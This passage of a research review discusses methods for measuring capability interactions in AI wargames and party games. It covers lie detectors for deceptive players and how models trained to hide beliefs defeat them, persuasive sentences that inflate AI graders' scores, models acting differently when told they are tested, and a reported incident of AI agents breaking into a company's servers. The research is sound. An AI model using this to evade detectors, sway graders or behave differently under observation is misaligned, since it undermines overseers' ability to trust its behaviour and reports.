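| DeLeeuw and colleagues | A false claim about the player's own side | Covers one lie at one scripted moment |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | A statement the model believes to be false | Misses silence and misleading truths |
| Casey and colleagues | Withholding or misusing information that others need | Includes conduct that many people wouldn't call deception |

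Broken promises could also be used to label lies, but some result from changes of plan or clerical errors. *WOLF* (2025) notes that several earlier tests with social-deduction games recorded who won but not which statements were lies, so they can't be used to check a lie detector statement by statement.

Casey and colleagues took more care than most researchers. Three judge models labelled the messages without being told who was informed or how the game ended, and fixed rules combined these labels with the players' moves to assign a category. Three people checked 24 games and agreed with the category 85% of the time on average. The researchers also asked each player for private thoughts but excluded them from the classification, since the recording wasn't hidden from the model.

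### Does a better player become harder to read?

None of these results shows whether a detector gets worse as the player gets better. To find out, an experimenter needs a weaker and a stronger version of the same player, and a detector that flags statements at a fixed threshold. Let F be the share of statements it flags. The interaction is then

I = (F<sub>lie, strong</sub> − F<sub>honest, strong</sub>) − (F<sub>lie, weak</sub> − F<sub>honest, weak</sub>).

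The four-condition formula applies here too, with honesty and playing strength as the two factors. Suppose the detector flags 80% of the weak player's lies, 60% of the strong player's lies, and 2% of each player's honest statements. The interaction is −20 percentage points. It would also be −20 points if the detector caught 80% of the strong player's lies but flagged 22% of its honest statements, so the experimenter should report all four rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction in the first example, they need about 86 lies and 86 honest statements from each player, with each lie taken from a separate game.

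The harder problem is changing the player's strength without changing other things that affect the detector. Training a model to plan better also changes its activations. A probe fitted before that training could then fail because the direction it reads has moved, even if the lies are no better hidden. The experimenter can test for this by fitting a new probe to the stronger player, and by training another copy of the original model for just as long on something unrelated to the game. If the old probe fails on that copy too, the failure isn't specific to better planning.

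A stronger player may also lie more or less often, but how often it lies doesn't measure how well it hides its lies. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission to deceive raised GPT-5's deception density from 0.64 to 0.78 without helping it win. A stronger player might also replace crude lies with misleading truths, so the experimenter should report results for each kind of deception separately.

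Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso wrote that it would be important to learn whether simple probes can still detect more deceptive models. Their conference slides list as future work training a superhuman deceiver and then studying it.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, come closest, although they compared different models and didn't use a game. They prompted 31 open models to lie about trivia and tested four detectors: two probes, a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions, and a judge model that read the chain of thought. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents that were secretly sabotaging a task, and found that almost every probe improved with model size within two model families. Larger models may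 more clearly represent the difference between what they believe and what they say.

This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what would happen if one player learned to negotiate better. None of these models had learned to deceive in order to win, and nobody had trained them to evade the detectors. When Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold and deny a hidden belief, three of the detectors became much worse. The table shows their median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

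| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They recognise a circularity that would also affect a wargame. To prove that a statement was a lie, a researcher has to establish what the model believed, which already requires a way of detecting lies. If the proof comes from a diary in which Germany's model plans to enter Tyrolia, the test will contain only lies that a reader of the diary could catch.

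The first probe's AUROC on the trained lies was 0.75, although its accuracy was only 0.52. It still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated the two. Cooney and colleagues also re-examined an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected an error in how its threshold was set, it caught 73%. Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better on trained lies, using more varied training data and larger probes. They tested eight models, seven of them from Cooney's team, and got AUROCs above 0.90 for five. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, these figures don't show that the threshold problem is solved.

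A training run in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) produced much of what the missing experiment needs. The team trained Qwen3-235B at full-press Diplomacy for 25 rounds, for about $30,000, and one of their two runs improved steadily. Copies of the model saved during that run would be weaker and stronger versions of one player. The team instead studied how the player's behaviour changed. They ran its transcripts through a Gemma model with a sparse autoencoder, so the features describe the player's text, not its own activations. Among other changes, the player increasingly took on the persona of Napoleon.

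They also found that diaries can mislead. The training gave a small reward for each message, and the player learned to send duplicates. It then began to write duplicate diary entries as well, which earned nothing. A researcher who used the diary to infer the player's intentions could mistake the repetition for growing commitment to a plan.

### Explanations for a human partner

In many wargames, the person reading an AI's reasons is a teammate deciding whether to follow its advice. The reasons inform this teammate if they make it easier to tell good advice from bad, and merely persuade if they make the teammate more likely to accept both. Suppose players accept 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice when the AI gives no reasons. If reasons raise these figures to 80% and 60%, players follow the AI more often but judge its advice no better. If acceptance of good advice rises to 70% and acceptance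 of bad advice falls to 30%, the reasons have informed them. A study that measures only how often people follow advice can't show whether the reasons informed them or merely persuaded them.

People's opinions of an explanation also don't reliably show whether it is useful. Yan and colleagues asked three experts to rate hypotheses about how the Diplomacy player had changed during training. The experts found 90% of the hypotheses from a language model's summaries helpful, but only 3 of those 14 hypotheses significantly improved other language models' accuracy at telling early passages from late ones. The experts found 85% of the hypotheses from groups of related sparse autoencoder features helpful, and 26 of those 29 improved the models' accuracy. The researchers then gave a similar task to 32 volunteers. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by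 52 percentage points, while one about switching languages lowered it by 28. These figures are rough because there were only about 15 responses per hypothesis.

True and useful advice can fail to persuade. When the informed player in Four Bridges openly named the bad room, at least one other player entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% of the other games. Players who questioned an honest warning entered the room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't. Once everyone knew that somebody had the information, honest warnings almost always worked, and a player entered the bad room in only 1 of 229 games.

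The length of a warning may also affect whether players believe it. Casey and colleagues compared their steered model with a version trained to be honest. Both usually warned the other players several times. The steered model wrote longer warnings, which 4% of the players questioned, and nobody entered the bad room. The trained model wrote one-line warnings, which 37% questioned, and somebody entered the room in 22% of games. Other differences between the two models could explain this, and the listeners were all language models. But if length does make true warnings more convincing, it may also make false warnings more convincing.

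### Snow Globe and advice from Cicero

Two studies have given human players AI advisers. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with the agency, ran in April 2025. Six people worked out a response to an invented geopolitical crisis. Each had an assistant based on GPT-4o and could choose its character from six options, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a tactician.

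The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5. All respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so probably only four people answered. More importantly, the survey measured only whether the assistants seemed accurate. Checking their actual accuracy would have been difficult because the assistants had to invent plausible details about fictional countries. Brennan and colleagues regard such invention as an advantage in a wargame.

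The chat logs are more informative. Only one player, who had much more prompting experience than the others, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. The assistants' characters also affected their advice when players hadn't asked for this. When a player asked about Ukraine, the tactician discussed both the short and the long term, but then emphasized Ukraine's immediate role. A player who forgot which character they had chosen could mistake this emphasis for a neutral assessment. Brennan and colleagues didn't test whether players followed good advice more often than bad.

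*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* measured behaviour much more closely. Feng Gu and colleagues turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus, which suggested orders and messages to 41 players over twelve Diplomacy games. Each turn, the researchers randomly gave each player advice on orders, messages, both or neither.

| Players | Advice on orders accepted | Advice on messages accepted |
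|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Acceptance understates the advice's influence, because players often reworded a suggested message or used only some of the suggested orders. Overlap between the advice and the final orders overstates it. Novices' orders matched 80% of Pholus's advice at the start of a turn, but Pholus took the player's own orders and messages into account, so some of this agreement came from Pholus following the player. By the end of the turn, the overlap had fallen by about 10%, which suggests that novices weren't simply copying.

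Players gained the most centres when they had both kinds of advice. Advice on messages added to the benefit of advice on orders, but on its own it was associated with worse results. Planning and negotiation may therefore interact in human players, perhaps because a suggested message is of little use to someone who doesn't know the plan behind it. The evidence is weak because turns from the same game are not independent.

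Gu and colleagues didn't sort the advice into good and bad, so the acceptance rates don't show whether players judged it well. Novices may have accepted more of it because they needed more help or because they couldn't recognise a poor suggestion. In one case, rejecting the advice worked. Italy's player had taken Warsaw from Russia, and Pholus's advice was to feign ignorance when Russia asked about the attack. The player asked Turkey for support instead and kept Warsaw. Some players also found the advice short-sighted in complex positions, particularly those involving allies.

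Pholus offered orders and messages without reasons, so the study can't show what explanations would add. The paper notes that experiments in other fields conflict. Some found that explanations improve people's decisions, while others found that people rely even on wrong explanations.

Cicero's planner would make a direct test fairly easy, because it estimates the expected score from each set of orders. An experimenter could offer players either the planner's best orders or orders it rates as clearly worse, with or without reasons, and record which they accept. In the earlier example, the informative explanation widened the gap in acceptance between good and bad advice from 20 to 40 percentage points. Detecting that effect would take about 700 independent pieces of advice. The twelve games produced 872 suggested orders for novices, but many revised earlier advice from the same turn, so the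 test would need considerably more games.

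## How much of the result comes from the referee and the test conditions?

Diplomacy's fixed rules leave nothing for a referee to decide, but an open-ended wargame needs a referee, and researchers increasingly use a language model. A different referee, or the same one on a second attempt, may give the same player a different score. A sentence in the prompt telling the player it is taking a test can also change the score. Raising or lowering every score equally would leave the measured interaction between capabilities unchanged, but these influences can affect some scores much more than others.

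### One move under four methods

In the influenza game, for example, the northern health director asks retired nurses to come back for a month. She puts the chance of success at 60% and gives three reasons why the plan should work and one why it might not. The adjudicator sets a difficulty (the number a 20-sided die has to reach) and a modifier (added to the roll), and the die shows 10.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, compared four methods of adjudicating moves of this kind. Under rigid adjudication, the rulebook decides everything. Epstein's rule for the difficulty is

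(100 − stated percentage) / 5 + 1,

rounded to a whole number, so a stated 60% gives 9. The modifier is the number of reasons for minus the number against, up to 3 either way, with a further adjustment for resources that doesn't matter here. Under semi-rigid adjudication, a judge starts from the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them, giving a reason. Under free adjudication, the judge sets both numbers and treats the player's 60% as one more claim. On a panel, several judges each rule freely, and the median of the chances they imply decides the difficulty.

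| Method | Ruling | Chance of success | Result on a roll of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Difficulty 9, modifier +2 | 70% | Success (12 against 9) |
| Semi-rigid | Difficulty 9, modifier cut to 0 because the three reasons make the same point | 60% | Success (10 against 9) |
| Free | Difficulty 12, no modifier | 45% | Failure (10 against 12) |
| Panel | Judges imply 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, so the difficulty is 8 | 65% | Success (10 against 8) |

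The nurses and the semi-rigid ruling are invented, but Epstein reports the rigid and free rulings for a single action in a real exercise, on the same roll of 10. The panel's estimates come from another action in that exercise. Its four judges disagreed less than their difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12 suggest, because they also applied modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6. The judges who chose 11 and 17, for example, both gave the action a 65% chance.

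*Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), a set of slides from the head of the British military's wargaming school, also lists voting, consensus and "Senior Officer Present" among the adjudication methods practitioners use.

### The adjudicator as a player

In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that adjudicators are the dominant players in a wargame, though designers wrongly treat them as impartial controllers. An adjudicator decides what has happened, and everyone else has to continue from that ruling. In the influenza game, the epidemiologist's ruling left the north with no nurses to trade, so a tester's score for the northern director's negotiating on the next turn would partly reflect that ruling.

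Downes-Martin thinks the usual methods fail when a game explores a new kind of problem, such as a regional nuclear conflict, because there is little experience or data to guide the rulings. Designers are also most likely to want an open-ended game for these problems. According to Epstein's summary, Downes-Martin proposes analysing adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as players' behaviour, and Epstein's experiment does this.

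### The same judge on a second run

Epstein took 378 actions from nine games of an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fixed scripts supplied the moves of seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator. Epstein kept each action and its die roll and changed only the adjudicator, so any change in the outcome had to come from the ruling. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each adjudicated alone and also served on a panel with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6.

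Epstein then had Opus and Gemini judge the same actions again. The table shows how many outcomes changed between runs of the same judge.

| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one judge with the other changed 7.7% of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 17.5% under free adjudication. Even two judges with identical views would disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself on repeated rulings. Subtracting that rate leaves a difference of about 3 percentage points under either method, which nine games are too few to confirm. Under free adjudication, most of the apparent disagreement between the judges therefore came from each judge's own inconsistency.

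Copying the rulebook doesn't fully explain why the semi-rigid judges were consistent. Opus was more consistent than Gemini, even though it kept the rulebook's difficulty in only 16% of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini.

Inconsistent rulings make an interaction harder to detect. Suppose each action has a usual ruling, and the judge departs from it with probability *e*, whatever the action. Two runs then disagree with probability

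D = 2*e*(1 − *e*),

and every difference between success rates, including an interaction, shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. Because (1 − 2*e*)² = 1 − 2D, an experimenter needs roughly 1/(1 − 2D) times as many actions to detect the same underlying effect. With Opus as the judge, that means 6% more actions under semi-rigid adjudication and 47% more under free adjudication. These figures are rough, since real judges probably waver mostly on close calls.

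### Forty changes and a total that moved by eight

The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes mostly cancelled out, the number of actions that passed rose only from 271 to 279. Opus as a free judge changed 47 outcomes and raised the total by only nine. Epstein warns that checking these adjudicators for bias by their pass rates would have found nothing wrong.

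For a study of interactions, it matters which actions had different outcomes. If the panel's 24 new successes had all been attempts at persuasion and its 16 new failures had all been multi-step plans, the total would still have risen by eight. But the players would have looked better at persuasion and worse at planning than they did under the rulebook.

A conclusion that rests on only a few rulings is especially vulnerable to changes in judging. One of the exercise's published findings, that the actors would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents, depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every adjudicator's first run. Another, that the next generation of agents would take up its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. When Epstein repeated four of the combinations of judge and method, the number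 of games in which this second finding held changed every time, rising once and falling three times. Epstein therefore recommends publishing the number of rulings behind each conclusion. A claim that persuasion rescued a bad plan might easily depend on one ruling per game, about whether an ally agreed to help.

Neither disagreement among the panel's members nor their reported confidence helped identify which rulings were fragile. Epstein had predicted that the panel would depart from the rulebook more often when its members disagreed widely, but the correlation was 0.02. No member reported a confidence low enough to count as "not sure" in 1,511 rulings.

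### A consistent referee can still be wrong

A rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it can still produce bad rulings. Epstein's version sets the difficulty from the player's own estimate of her chance of success, so the northern director could claim 90% instead of 60%. The difficulty would fall from 9 to 3, and her real chance of success would rise from 70% to 95% (a roll of 1 always fails), though her plan would be no better. Epstein points out that traditional rigid adjudication avoids this problem because its tables don't depend on the player's claims.

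No player in the experiment exploited the rule, because scripts fixed their claims. Live players might learn to overstate their chances or to write the kind of argument a particular judge likes. They would also react to the rulings. If the director failed to get her nurses on the second turn, she would play the rest of the game differently, so one changed ruling might decide the result or make no difference by the end. Epstein fixed the players' moves because otherwise nobody could tell whether a later change came from the adjudicator or from the players' reactions. The percentages therefore describe only rulings, and the effect on whole games remains unknown.

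The exercise also has no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the semi-rigid judges, which were more consistent, were also more accurate. Epstein plans to have two human wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI judges' rulings. That would at least show which AI judges' rulings were closest to those of experienced people.

### A judge who likes fluent arguments

A judge's mistakes are easier to catch in mathematics, where the wording of a solution shouldn't affect its score. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to incorrect solutions and had 14 language models score them from 0 to 5. All 14 were susceptible. The most effective sentences appealed to consistency, for example by telling the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before. On one set of problems, these raised the average score GPT-3.5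 gave from 3.88 to 4.19. Most effects were smaller, and the models are now old. But larger models weren't much more resistant, and prompts designed to counter the effect only partly worked.

A wargame adjudicator can't ignore eloquence, because some moves are speeches. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI judges in court. Judges must be open to argument to give the parties a fair hearing, but they aren't deciding a case on its merits if they always side with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis took 15 cases that had divided human appeal judges and varied the skill of the advocate on each side while keeping the facts the same. An experimenter could test a wargame adjudicator in the same way.

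Without such a test, a judge who likes fluent arguments could make planning and persuasion appear to interact when they don't. Suppose the health directors' moves concern only supplies in their own hospitals and require no persuasion. A fair judge would pass 40% of a weak planner's moves and 60% of a strong planner's, however well they were written. The actual judge adds 1 to the modifier for each fluently written reason, which raises a move's chance of success by 5 percentage points on a 20-sided die. The weak planner gives one reason for each move, and the strong planner gives three.

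| Player | Plain writing | Fluent writing | Gain from fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Strong planner | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

The measured interaction is 15 − 5 = 10 points. A tester would report that persuasion helps a good planner more, although the player persuaded only the referee. If the referee had added the same bonus to every fluent move, the tester would have overrated persuasion but found no interaction.

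To detect this bias, the tester can have another model rewrite each move in plain language, check that the content is unchanged, and submit both versions to the judge. This works for moves about hospital supplies but not for a speech meant to calm a crowd, because the wording of the speech is part of the move.

### One sentence about being tested

The instructions to the player can distort results just as unevenly. Duffy and colleagues' more aggressive Diplomacy prompts contained strategic advice, but a sentence that gives no advice can also change what a model does.

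In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to play a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. The prompt gave five forecasts, each low or high, and Chupilkin used all 32 combinations. Each model gave ten ratings per combination with the basic prompt and ten with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

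Across the 12,800 answers, the sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, a fall of 13.4 points (95% interval 10.7 to 16.2). All 20 models became less willing. The fall ranged from 5.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average fell to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which forecasts mattered. The next table shows how much the ratings changed, regardless of direction, when each forecast went from low to high. Changes are in standard deviations of a model's ratings under the same prompt, to adjust for the narrower range of ratings when the sentence was present.

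| Forecast | Basic prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

On average, the models gave slightly more weight to civilian victims, but the increase could be due to chance. They mainly gave less weight to whether the war would succeed and whether the public would support it.

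This could matter a lot for measuring planning, because a plan is useful only to a player who acts on its expected consequences. The invented Diplomacy player B gained four centres from messages when it planned strongly and none when it planned weakly. If a sentence about testing made B disregard its forecasts, strong planning might add nothing, leaving B with four centres in all four conditions. The interaction would disappear even though B could still plan and negotiate as well as before. A tester who included the sentence in every prompt would have measured the interaction only for a model that has been told it is being tested.

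Including such a sentence only in the games with messages would be worse, because if it made the model more cautious, messages would appear to make planning less useful.

Chupilkin's experiment doesn't show that either of these things happens in a wargame. The models answered single questions without an opponent, and their ratings reflect their priorities more than their ability. The added sentence was also unusually direct, and Chupilkin doesn't treat the change as evidence of deception. Still, leaving out such a sentence may not be enough, because a model can sometimes recognise a test without being told.

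### More runs of the same model

Running more games doesn't remove a bias that every game shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. A hundred weighings give a precise weight that is still too high.

In the example of the judge who likes fluent arguments, the true interaction is zero. With 100 moves in each condition and a standard deviation of about 0.5, the interaction's standard error is about 10 percentage points, and a typical 95% interval would run from about −10 to +30, which includes zero. With 10,000 moves in each condition, the interval would run from about 8 to 12 and wrongly exclude zero.

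League and Dawson found a persistent bias of this kind in a player. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They think the model was reciting history instead of reasoning about the position. Repeating the same game would only have made the result look more reliable. A better check is to change the position until invading would be foolish and see whether France still invades.

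League and Dawson recommend looking for bias by comparing a model with something outside it, such as a mathematically optimal strategy or the choices of human players. They also recommend varying the model's version, developer and instructions. But models from different developers can make the same mistake. Epstein describes a question about Australian clinical policy that eight AI systems answered wrongly. An AI auditor then agreed with them rather than with the policy document. A panel of judges from four companies could also share an error.

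### What a study should report

The easiest control is to have the judge rule on the same moves again, because nobody has to replay the game. The study should report how many rulings change in each of its four conditions, since a judge might rule more consistently on plans than on speeches.

Several judges from different developers should rule on the same moves, and the study should report the interaction under each judge separately. If the interaction is 10 points under one judge and zero under another, an average of 5 matches neither result. Epstein also asks researchers to publish the adjudication method, the judge's exact version and settings, its instructions and the software that runs it. They should also state how much of the score depends on judgement. If fixed rules award 85% of the available points, changing the judge can affect only the other 15%, though this might still change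 the order of two players with similar scores.

The opponents should include several different models, and none of the players should be the same model as the judge. Epstein cites earlier work in which AI judges favoured their own writing. Players should swap seats, and the judge should read competing moves in both orders. Otherwise a judge that favours the northern county, or whichever argument comes first, could make one player look more capable than the other.

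Finally, researchers should treat telling the player about the test as a factor in the experiment, as Chupilkin recommends. Running the four conditions with and without this disclosure gives eight conditions and two estimates of the interaction:

J = I<sub>told</sub> − I<sub>not told</sub>.

J measures how much the interaction depends on the disclosure. Measuring J as precisely as a single interaction takes twice as many conditions and twice as many games in each, or four times as many games in total. Researchers who can run only the original four conditions should use the same wording about the test in all of them and publish that wording in full.

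## When is a wargame worth its cost compared with a simpler test?

Controls for the referee and the prompt make an expensive study even more expensive. Suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points between planning and negotiation. Wins and losses have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the experiment needs 784 games in each of the four conditions, or 3,136 in total. Duffy and colleagues paid $12.50 for a game of Diplomacy with o3, and at that price the games would cost $39,200. Party games are far cheaper. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, spent about 5 cents per game on each commercial model they tested, so the same number of games would cost less than $160. This is partly because the models were cheaper and partly because most party games are much shorter than Diplomacy.

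The saving is only worth having if the cheaper game can answer the question.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Finding the cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Whether a model has one capability under fixed conditions | What happens when the model needs other capabilities too | Easy, because little else varies |
| Small game that needs two capabilities | Whether one chosen pair interacts in that game | Other pairs, and effects that take many turns | Fairly easy, because the tester can remove one demand |
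| Set of games with different demands | How a model's strengths vary from game to game | Why they vary, since the games differ in many ways | Hard without further experiments |
| Full wargame | How a model plays against opponents who respond over many turns | Which capability produced the result | Hardest, and usually requires replays |

### Changing beliefs without a word

A tester learns most from an isolated test and a small game when both use the same material. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pair. In the game, a model receives a list of beliefs that certain characters should end up with, and it has to produce those beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, without telling anyone anything.

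Suppose the goal is for Olivia to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. The model has to let her see the machine in the kitchen, send her away, and move the machine to the lobby without her seeing. If the belief should be true, the model only has to put Olivia and the machine in the kitchen together. Harder tasks combine up to three goals or involve one character's belief about what another believes.

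For the isolated test, Slater and colleagues generated a story in which the same goals were met and asked the model what each character believed. Both versions require theory of mind, but only the game requires planning. Six models attempted 600 tasks in each version, 440 of which involved a false belief. The table gives the four stronger models' success rates on those 440.

| Model | Answered all the questions | Produced all the beliefs |
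|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The models rank in opposite orders on the questions and in the game. The differences on the questions are small, and Opus beat Sonnet by a single task. But a tester who used the questions to draw up a shortlist would have dropped GPT-5 first, even though it was the only model to do better in the game than the 40 people who tried it.

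GPT-5's answers to the questions also didn't show which tasks it would find hard. It failed 27% of the game tasks when it had got the matching questions wrong, and 18% when it had got them right. On 74 tasks, it produced the beliefs in the game after failing the questions. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make tasks easier for them when they have to act. The game may also be easier because a model can choose a simple plan, whereas the questions are about a story it didn't write.

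In the study's regression on all the tasks, having to act multiplied Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.65 when the beliefs were true and by 0.13 when some were false. This is an interaction: acting and creating a false belief were much harder together than their separate effects would suggest, at least on the log-odds scale. The regression assumes that this extra difficulty is the same for every model.

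Slater and colleagues varied the task's demands without changing the model, so they avoided the side effects of altering its prompt or activations. But their result doesn't show whether better planning would improve a model's theory of mind. Requiring the model to act also adds demands besides planning, since the model must use its tools correctly and achieve every goal at once. And unlike Diplomacy players, the characters always go where the model sends them.

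### Does success carry over from one game to another?

A set of games might reveal a general skill at dealing with opponents, or only a different score for each game. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, report on a competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 AI agents. The agents played four games:

- Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide troops among battlefields
- a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with open discussion
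- Codenames, where players give a teammate one-word clues
- Secret Mafia, where the majority tries to identify hidden killers

The organisers scored agents with TrueSkill, a rating that moves further after a surprising result and comes with a margin of uncertainty.

Five agents built on small models completed the final stage in the first three games. Their published ratings give a rank correlation of 0.7 between Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Codenames has a correlation of −0.1 with Colonel Blotto and 0.1 with the Prisoner's Dilemma. This evidence is too weak to show whether skill in one game carries over to another, because a correlation of at least 0.7 among five agents would arise by chance about one time in nine, and the Codenames ratings are so close together that their order is uncertain.

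A simple isolated test of whether agents could produce legal moves would have caught many of the errors in one game competition before it began. One team's agent, STARS, came second at Colonel Blotto and last at Codenames, where it ended 17 of its 69 games by giving an illegal clue. In Secret Mafia, the top-rated small agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because of an opponent's error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly reflects who survived other players' mistakes.

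He and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison. Ten models played 22 different games from five families, 4,588 times in total, and fixed rules decided every outcome. The models, which included GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and seven open models with at most 32 billion parameters, are weak by today's standards. The researchers calculated Elo ratings for the 18 competitive games.

| Family | Example | Rank correlation with the overall rating |
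|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles | Werewolves | 0.96 |
| Alliances | Survivor | 0.85 |
| Simple strategic choices | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.55 |
| Bluffing | Coup | 0.47 |
| Bargaining and trade | Bohnanza | 0.04 |

The hidden-role games supplied 43% of the games behind the overall rating, so the 0.96 correlation partly compares those games with themselves. Chance variation between games can't explain why the other correlation is as low as 0.04, since He and colleagues estimate that it would have lowered a perfect correlation only to about 0.82. But the bargaining family contains just two competitive games, and with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.65.

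A high score in one game may also have little to do with the skill the game seems to test. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, where merchants try to bribe a sheriff into letting smuggled goods through. As sheriff, it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and 79% of those that didn't. It won by searching most bags, so its first place is poor evidence that it could tell which merchants were smuggling.

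Results carry over better between games of the same type. *GENSTRAT* (2026) rated models on 50 computer-generated betting games and predicted their strength on ten new ones before anyone played them. The rank correlation between predicted and observed strength was 0.96. For card games without betting, the correlation between the original ratings and observed strength was 0.83. But even similar games can favour different models. In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), Mistral-Small did well in two negotiation games and badly in a third.

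### Profiles and interactions

The scores from these tournaments don't measure how capabilities interact. Secret Mafia has more players than Colonel Blotto, different rules and far more talk, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of any capability. Both projects also include smaller experiments that come closer to measuring interactions.

One team in *MINDGAMES* added a memory and deduction layer to its agent, and its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team had also trained the model on games played by stronger ones, the agent with the layer won 45%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that such layers often do harm unless the model has learned to use them. The missing result is the win rate of a trained agent without the layer. If that rate is T, the interaction between training and the layer is

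I = (45 − T) − (16.7 − 25) = 53.3 − T.

If training alone would have raised the win rate to 53.3%, the layer lowered it by the same amount with and without training, and the interaction is zero. If training alone would have raised it to 30%, the interaction is +23 points.

He and colleagues came closer still by replaying Werewolves without its discussion phase, using the same models, roles and starting deals. Each day, the villagers vote to eliminate a player they hope is a werewolf. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 26 of 27 games with discussion and 8 without it. Based on the published totals, the other nine models' villagers won about 38% of games with discussion and 27% without. Discussion therefore raised GPT-5-mini's win rate by about 55 percentage points more than it raised the others', with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 75. The interaction is also positive on a logarithmic scale.

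Writing messages in the discussion phase gives a model extra room to reason, which might help even if nobody read them. He and colleagues tested this by replacing each discussion turn with a private reasoning turn, and GPT-5-mini's villagers won only 6 of 27 games. The benefit evidently came from exchanging messages. The whole discussion experiment covered four games and cost about $40 in fees for the commercial models.

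This is a well-controlled interaction between discussion and the choice of model, but it doesn't show which capability let GPT-5-mini benefit from discussion. An experimenter could learn more by keeping GPT-5-mini in every game and varying, for example, whether it receives a summary of who has accused whom.

### Evidence from outside games

People often need to know how a model will behave when it negotiates a contract or advises an official, but researchers mostly compare game results with other tests. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that models with higher scores on standard benchmarks generally did better in a buying and selling game, but GPT-4 Turbo scored well on the benchmarks and won only about 8% of its games as a seller. A study by He and colleagues found that models that kept secrets in a pair of party games also tended to do well on PrivacyLens, a test of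 whether a model recognises that it shouldn't share private information (the correlations were 0.76 and 0.65). Recognising a breach of privacy is different from avoiding one at work, and the researchers say they haven't established that their results carry over to dealings with people.

Lessons from one game may not help even in other games. When GPT-5-mini wrote itself advice after playing Werewolves, its win rate as a werewolf rose from 37% to 67%. Advice it had written after playing other games produced no clear improvement on average.

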